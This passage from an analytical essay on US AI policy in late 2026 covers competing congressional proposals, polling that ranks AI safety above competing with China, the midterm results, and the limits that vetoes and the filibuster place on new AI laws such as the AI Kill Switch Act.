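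Officials were divided. Sanders wanted a ban, while Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted mandatory safeguards and testing. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to make developers liable for harm. Under American law, a small number of people can block such proposals, since a hesitant majority in one chamber of Congress or an opposed president is enough.

In his answer on 11 September, Trump also accepted that there was a threat, but the referent object (the thing in danger) was the United States, and the danger was losing to a rival. This closely matches the rivalry that Sears blamed for failures to protect humanity.

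The public ranked the two dangers in the opposite order, putting unsafe AI above falling behind other countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% chose staying ahead of other countries. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Better forecasts of what AI will do might not have settled this disagreement, because it is about which danger matters more.

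In the autumn of 2026, Americans who wanted binding rules on AI had the public's moral support but no formal mandate.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in the US midterm elections on 3 November (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

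The exit poll doesn't show that voters were thinking about extinction. It combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of noise and electricity bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said that 81% of voters in his group's own polling wanted candidates who "support AI safety". Very few people would say they opposed safety, so this figure doesn't show much either.

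The election weakens the argument in the SmarterArticles essay that Americans fear extinction but do nothing about it. Its author wrote three weeks before the vote that "nothing happened" after the September warnings. The essay's main evidence was a march in London that drew about 300 people, but the march took place in February, half a year before the warnings. The essay also cites a March Gallup poll in which AI was missing from Americans' main worries, but Gallup had asked people to rate a list of 16 worries that didn't include AI.

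Some of the winners want exceptional measures. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Casar agreed. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports both statements and a social media post in which Trump said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

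Other Democrats have proposed measures closer to what poll respondents favoured. According to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reporting. Democrats who lead House committees have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

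Starting in January 2027, the new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents, but passing laws will be much harder. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Democrats will fall short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, and far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. His existing orders on AI stay in force unless he withdraws them or Congress passes a law overriding them.

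Bills with support in both parties, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, have the best chance of passing. Campaigners promoted the act again in November after a series of technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations. The administration said the failures weren't linked, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, says they still added to public concern about AI. If so, they had the kind of effect that Kasperson and colleagues described after Three Mile Island.
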